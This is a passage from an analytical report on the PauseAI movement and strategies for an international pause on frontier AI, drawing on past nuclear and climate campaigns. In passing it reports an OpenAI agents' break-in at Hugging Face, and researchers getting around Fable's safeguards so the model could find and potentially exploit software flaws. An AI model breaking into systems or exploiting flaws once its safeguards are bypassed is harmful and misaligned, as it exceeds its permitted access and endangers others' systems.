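British campaigns have also begun to multiply. According to Mills, two weeks after PauseAI's November rally, Extinction Rebellion and a group called Pull The Plug UK led hundreds of people through central London to demand urgent regulation and a halt to data centre expansion. Because the groups marched under their own names, PauseAI did not have to answer for their demands as it had for Elmore's posts.

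The Future of Life Institute connects several of these campaigns. It has given money to PauseAI and signed the declaration, and one of its cofounders helped start the coalition. According to Fournes, it spent $17 million in 2024, about 28 times what PauseAI spent in its first three years. Unlike a chapter, it has no seat in PauseAI's federation, but PauseAI has come within months of running out of money and would think carefully before losing a donor of that size.

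## What the earlier movements imply for frontier AI

Like PauseAI, the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign depended on a few large donors. AI campaigners, like earlier ones, work under national laws and need the support of national voters, but they want governments to act together. A shared name exposes each PauseAI group to the mistakes of the others, as it did in Fridays for Future. If the leading AI countries refused to join a treaty, their companies would be free to continue, just as the nuclear ban treaty binds no nuclear-armed state.

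### Few companies and little time

Opponents of nuclear power could fight reactors one at a time, in many countries' courts and councils. Frontier AI campaigners have fewer such opportunities because a few companies in the United States and China do most of the development. Australian campaigners, for example, have no local equivalent of the reactor site that protesters occupied at Wyhl.

However, this concentration is an advantage for a determined government. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, estimates that only a few thousand people know how to pursue superintelligence. They need tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, which come from a handful of factories and sit at known locations. The missiles covered by the INF Treaty were similarly concentrated, since two governments owned them all and could count them. But a trained AI model is a computer file, which is much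 easier to copy and hide than a missile launcher, so an AI treaty would probably have to limit training.

AI campaigners may also have less time. Eight years passed between NATO's missile decision and the INF Treaty, and ten between ICAN's launch and the adoption of the nuclear ban treaty. Da Rui and Fournes want PauseAI to reach critical mass in two or three years. They expect an agreement to become harder to reach as governments build AI into public services, infrastructure and defence, because limits would then hurt the governments' own suppliers.

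The European Parliament rejected ACTA less than six months after the EU signed it. The treaty needed Parliament's approval, so its opponents only had to win one vote. AI companies don't need a legislature's approval to train a new model, so campaigners have to win a new rule, which usually takes longer than blocking one.

A short deadline favours groups that can change their policy quickly. Friends of the Earth International holds its general meeting every two years, which would be too infrequent for deciding how to respond to models that companies replace every few months. PauseAI has built a rapid-response system to brief its volunteers after major events. By June 2026 it had used the system once, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos.

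### Donors whose wealth depends on AI

Greenpeace can refuse money from companies because it has a broad base of individual supporters. AI campaigns draw on far fewer donors, many of whom would lose money if AI companies did badly. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the field's main funders, are "pretty leveraged into AI".

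Anthropic's stock-market listing in November 2026 could add substantially to this wealth. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports an estimate that the company's charitable commitments were worth $156 billion at about $95 a share. These commitments consist of a company-owned fund, shares pledged by employees and Anthropic's matching contributions. Four days later, the share price was $87.64 and they were worth about $144 billion. The seven cofounders have also pledged 80% of their own shares, but Anthropic's filing describes these pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

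Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Alexander Berger, who runs the foundation Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to help investigate its agents' break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. Stan warns that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth.

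A campaign for a pause could also reduce its own income by succeeding. Suppose PauseAI raised the $1 million a year it wants for growth, and two-thirds came from donors with AI shares. If a pause cut the value of those shares by 80% and donations fell in proportion, its income would drop to about $470,000, still above the $300,000 it needs to survive. A crash in AI shares could have the same effect without a pause. One person Chen consulted reported an estimate from Claude of a 10% chance of an 80% fall within two years, and would have guessed higher if anything.

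Donors could influence the movement well before any crash. Somebody with most of their savings in Anthropic shares has a financial reason to prefer safeguards that let the company keep growing. This conflict of interest is weaker for employees who have irrevocably given shares away, since they no longer profit if those shares rise. Anthropic itself gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which advocates AI safeguards, more than 65 times what PauseAI spent in its first three years.

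Some donors want to support groups that Anthropic money will not reach. One reader of PauseAI's funding appeal was looking for causes that would not soon receive a lot of it, and thought PauseAI US might be a good choice because Elmore condemns working for the company.

### The chance that both countries agree

A pivotal state is a country without whose consent an international agreement would not achieve its purpose. For a treaty on frontier AI, the United States and China are both pivotal. If their decisions are independent, the chance that both agree is the product of their separate chances:

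P(both agree) = P(United States agrees) × P(China agrees)

If each of two countries has a 20% chance of agreeing, the chance that both agree is 4%. A campaign that raises one country's chance to 40% doubles the joint chance to 8%, while one that raises both to 30% brings it to 9%. Both strategies add 20 percentage points in total, but the even split does slightly better because the joint chance is the product of the two countries' chances.

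The same effort would probably achieve less in China than in the United States. Foreign non-profits need an approved Chinese sponsor and police registration to open an office there, and PauseAI has no organized presence in Asia. Suppose effort that would add 20 points in the United States would add only five in China. Dividing it equally would then give 30% × 22.5%, or 6.75%, which is worse than the 8% from concentrating it all in the United States. In this example, moving some effort to China makes sense only if effort there is more than half as effective as in the United States.

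The American and Chinese decisions on a treaty are also unlikely to be independent. Wiblin argues that if the American government wanted a treaty, it could share the technical evidence that had convinced it, offer concessions such as looser controls on chip exports, or threaten to race if China refused. Suppose China would have a 60% chance of agreeing once the United States had.

| Assumption | United States | China, if the United States agrees | Both agree |
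|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, at the start | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Independent, all effort on one country | 40% | 20% | 8% |
| Independent, effort divided | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| China more willing, at the start | 20% | 60% | 12% |
| China more willing, all effort on the United States | 40% | 60% | 24% |
| China more willing, effort divided | 30% | 70% | 21% |

Concentrating on the United States is now the better strategy. But China might see American willingness to stop as an opportunity to get ahead. If that cut China's chance of agreeing to 10%, the chance of both countries agreeing at the start would be only 2%.

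Da Rui and Fournes try to avoid this danger by asking for a binding treaty and never for a pause by one side. They also point to signs of concern in China. A 2024 Communist Party document called for AI safety oversight, and a 2025 government framework listed loss of control among the risks of AI. But they also mention reports that China is preparing a $295 billion plan for data centres.

Leading Chinese scientists, including Andrew Yao, have signed international statements on catastrophic AI risk. They are the closest parallel to the Soviet scientists who advised Mikhail Gorbachev's government against copying Ronald Reagan's missile defence plan. If Evangelista's account of the Soviet Union also holds for China, such insiders could achieve more than a local chapter of a foreign campaign.

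The American and Chinese governments discussed AI at two summits between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in autumn 2026. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents after the first summit, in September. The second was in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump described agreement on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account said that AI should remain "always under human control".

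These talks make a treaty easier to imagine, but none of the announcements limits the training of AI systems. The announcements also came from the two governments, so campaigners cannot count them as a success without evidence that public pressure contributed to them.

### Whether other countries can move them

Most of PauseAI's chapters are in countries that could not stop frontier development by themselves. One reader of its appeal gave this as the main reason for not donating. The reader guessed that a treaty would be three times as likely to succeed if it started with American policymakers instead of Australian ones, but admitted having no evidence for the number.

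A PauseAI volunteer in Australia replied that the country has some influence over both the United States and China, because it has good relations with the first and trades heavily with the second. Another respondent argued that countries outside both camps could propose terms that neither superpower would have to treat as a surrender, and suggested Indonesia, Vietnam and Singapore, describing them as having no active security disputes with either power. Vietnam is a poor example because it and China both claim islands in the South China Sea, but Singapore fits the description better.

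The penalty matters less to volunteers than to donors, who can send the same money to Washington instead. The Australian volunteer agreed that approaching American policymakers directly would be best, but could not do so as an Australian. For that volunteer, the alternative to lobbying in Canberra may be not lobbying at all.

Even for a donor, a threefold penalty would not by itself determine where to spend money. Suppose winning over the American government cost $30 million and winning over the Australian one cost $5 million. Australia would provide a third of the effect for a sixth of the price, so each dollar would achieve twice as much there. If the penalty were thirtyfold, each dollar would achieve only a fifth as much in Australia as in the United States.

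The nuclear campaigns suggest that the penalty varies greatly between countries. Norway, Mexico and Austria helped ICAN win a treaty, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Western European governments had more influence on the INF Treaty because the United States needed their territory for its missiles. A country that supplies something essential to AI companies could have similar influence. The Netherlands has a stronger position in AI than its size suggests because the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it needs export licences from the Dutch government.

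The European Union's influence comes from its market. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the AI Act, suggested extending the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI towards conditional limits on development above certain levels of capability. Da Rui and Fournes credit PauseAI's conference in Brussels with prompting his proposal. The code is voluntary, so the extension would be a modest step even if the EU adopted it.

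Other governments can also bring the United States and China together. Da Rui and Fournes cite Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where both countries signed a declaration on AI risks. They also mention a moratorium on human cloning as an international agreement that needed no strong public movement, but the United Nations declaration on cloning is not binding, which weakens the example.

Wiblin proposes the bolder step of having a middle power declare a national emergency over recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build better AI systems. This could make it more acceptable for other governments to treat the issue as urgent. No government has tried it, so its effect is unknown.

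On this evidence, affiliates outside the United States and China are most valuable where their government controls something AI companies need, or where both powers trust it to host talks. The number of countries with a chapter is therefore a poor measure of how close a movement is to a treaty. PauseAI Germany has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, and those members' support would matter most if it changed what Germany pressed for in the EU.

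### Action without a movement

Critics of PauseAI argue that governments may restrict AI without organized public pressure. The CeSIA commenter who cited the "Fable ban" also thought that people in contact with the White House probably had much more influence than a movement.

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), Anthropic said the ban forced it to withdraw both models from all users. The government did not order the company to stop training them.

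Anthropic traced the government's concern to researchers at Amazon, its main cloud provider, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The workaround let the model discover software flaws and potentially exploit them. Fortune (2026) reported on 27 June that the department had allowed a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June, 18 days after the order, Anthropic announced that Fable was widely available. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

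That month the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to government-approved customers, and the company temporarily did so. Trump had meanwhile signed an executive order that set up voluntary security checks of up to 30 days before the release of advanced models.

These events support the critics' basic point. Officials acted within days of Fable's release, and nobody has identified a public campaign that made them do so.

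Fournes conceded the point but replied that PauseAI's claim is about a binding, lasting and internationally coordinated pause, which would constrain a powerful industry and, in some officials' eyes, national supremacy. He argued that campaigners can try to influence a few people at the top of government or build pressure further down. Success at the top has a larger effect, but the industry already spends heavily on access there, while few groups organize voters.

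The quick reversal strengthens his reply. The same administration that imposed the restrictions lifted most of them in less than three weeks. It had acted on a specific security problem, so it had little reason to keep the restrictions once it was satisfied with Anthropic's response. A pause would have to last even when companies said they had fixed the latest problem.

But the episode does not show that a movement would make restrictions last. A better test would be a limit on training that stayed in force through a year of industry lobbying. If it lasted without organized public support, PauseAI's argument would be much weaker. Benjamin Schmidt of PauseAI Germany also conceded that officials who already understand the danger need less pressure from voters, and thought campaigners could help shape Germany's planned AI security institute. For such work, a small team of policy experts may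 be more useful than a large federation.

### Three designs for an AI movement

The earlier cases offer some support for three ways of organizing an AI movement, along with warnings about each.

| Design | Supporting case | Likely failure | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| One international organization | Human Rights Watch, which gained worldwide influence with its own staff | Loss of central income stops work in many countries | Less than three months of free reserves, or one donor who provides over half the budget |
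| Licensed federation | Greenpeace, which keeps 25 organizations to a common programme | The centre cannot control an affiliate that matters | Affiliates refuse the licence or keep control of the shared accounts |
| Separate names and a common demand | ICAN, whose partners won a treaty | Partners agree on too little, or on a treaty the pivotal states can ignore | Partners disagree about details, or win support only outside the pivotal states |

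A single organization suits work that needs speed and expert knowledge. ControlAI can give every legislator the same briefing and change it overnight. But it risks gaining acceptance without changing policy, as Gamson's data suggested for centralized groups. If many of its parliamentary supporters were absent when a relevant bill came up, that would suggest briefings alone could not achieve more. The organization also needs a financial reserve, because when 350.org's central budget shrank, programmes in several countries ended at once.

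A licensed federation can give new volunteers a known name, training and advice. A PauseAI Australia director describes a volunteer's proposal for ethical investment guidelines that would consider a company's contribution to catastrophic risk. When the director raised the idea with other chapters, a representative who had worked on climate change warned within minutes that companies might set up a sham consortium, as some had done to appear green. Groups outside a federation might not have received this warning.

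Da Rui and Fournes list signs that a federation is drifting, such as chapters whose messages diverge from its core values and newcomers who join to redirect it. They also watch for supporters who describe themselves as against technology, and for people who use PauseAI's own material to argue for a race with China. They consider drift "reversible by design" because of the brand licence, but the licence did not help in the dispute with PauseAI US. Greenpeace's licence is stronger because its central body owned the name before most of today's affiliates joined.

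Separate names let supporters back a demand without joining the organization that promotes it. The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence attracted far more support than a similar one from PauseAI. The CeSIA commenter thought PauseAI's reputation was the reason. Fournes attributed the difference mainly to money and reach, but added that prominent scientists such as Yoshua Bengio keep some distance from PauseAI to protect a middle position. On either explanation, a demand shared by several organizations can win supporters whom PauseAI cannot.

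This design also handles conflicts over money better. One group can accept donations from Anthropic employees while another refuses them, and the second does not have to explain the first one's decision. In a federation with a common name, one affiliate's donor can become a problem for all the others.

The design's weakness is that governments and companies can win over some partners with a weak version of the demand. One commenter on PauseAI's appeal passed on a warning that AI companies could take over a large movement and gain power from it. The example was America's Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress created to regulate the railways but critics say came to serve them. PauseAI answered that a clear demand, backed by carefully drafted policy, makes such tampering easier to notice. The climate movement's split over carbon markets suggests that partners need to settle the details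 before a government offers some of them a compromise.

The case for separate names is strongest in the United States, where PauseAI does not control the use of its own name and ControlAI and Irreplaceable already campaign under their own names. A Chinese partner could also endorse a common demand without taking orders from a foreign headquarters, although it would need the state's tolerance, as IPPNW's Soviet affiliate did. Elsewhere, a licensed federation may be better for volunteers who have no organization yet, and it could join the wider coalition as one partner.

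For this to work, the partners would have to agree on the terms of a pause, including which models a treaty should cover and what evidence would allow training to resume. If PauseAI, ControlAI and Irreplaceable gave an American senator different answers on these points, the senator would have a good excuse not to act.
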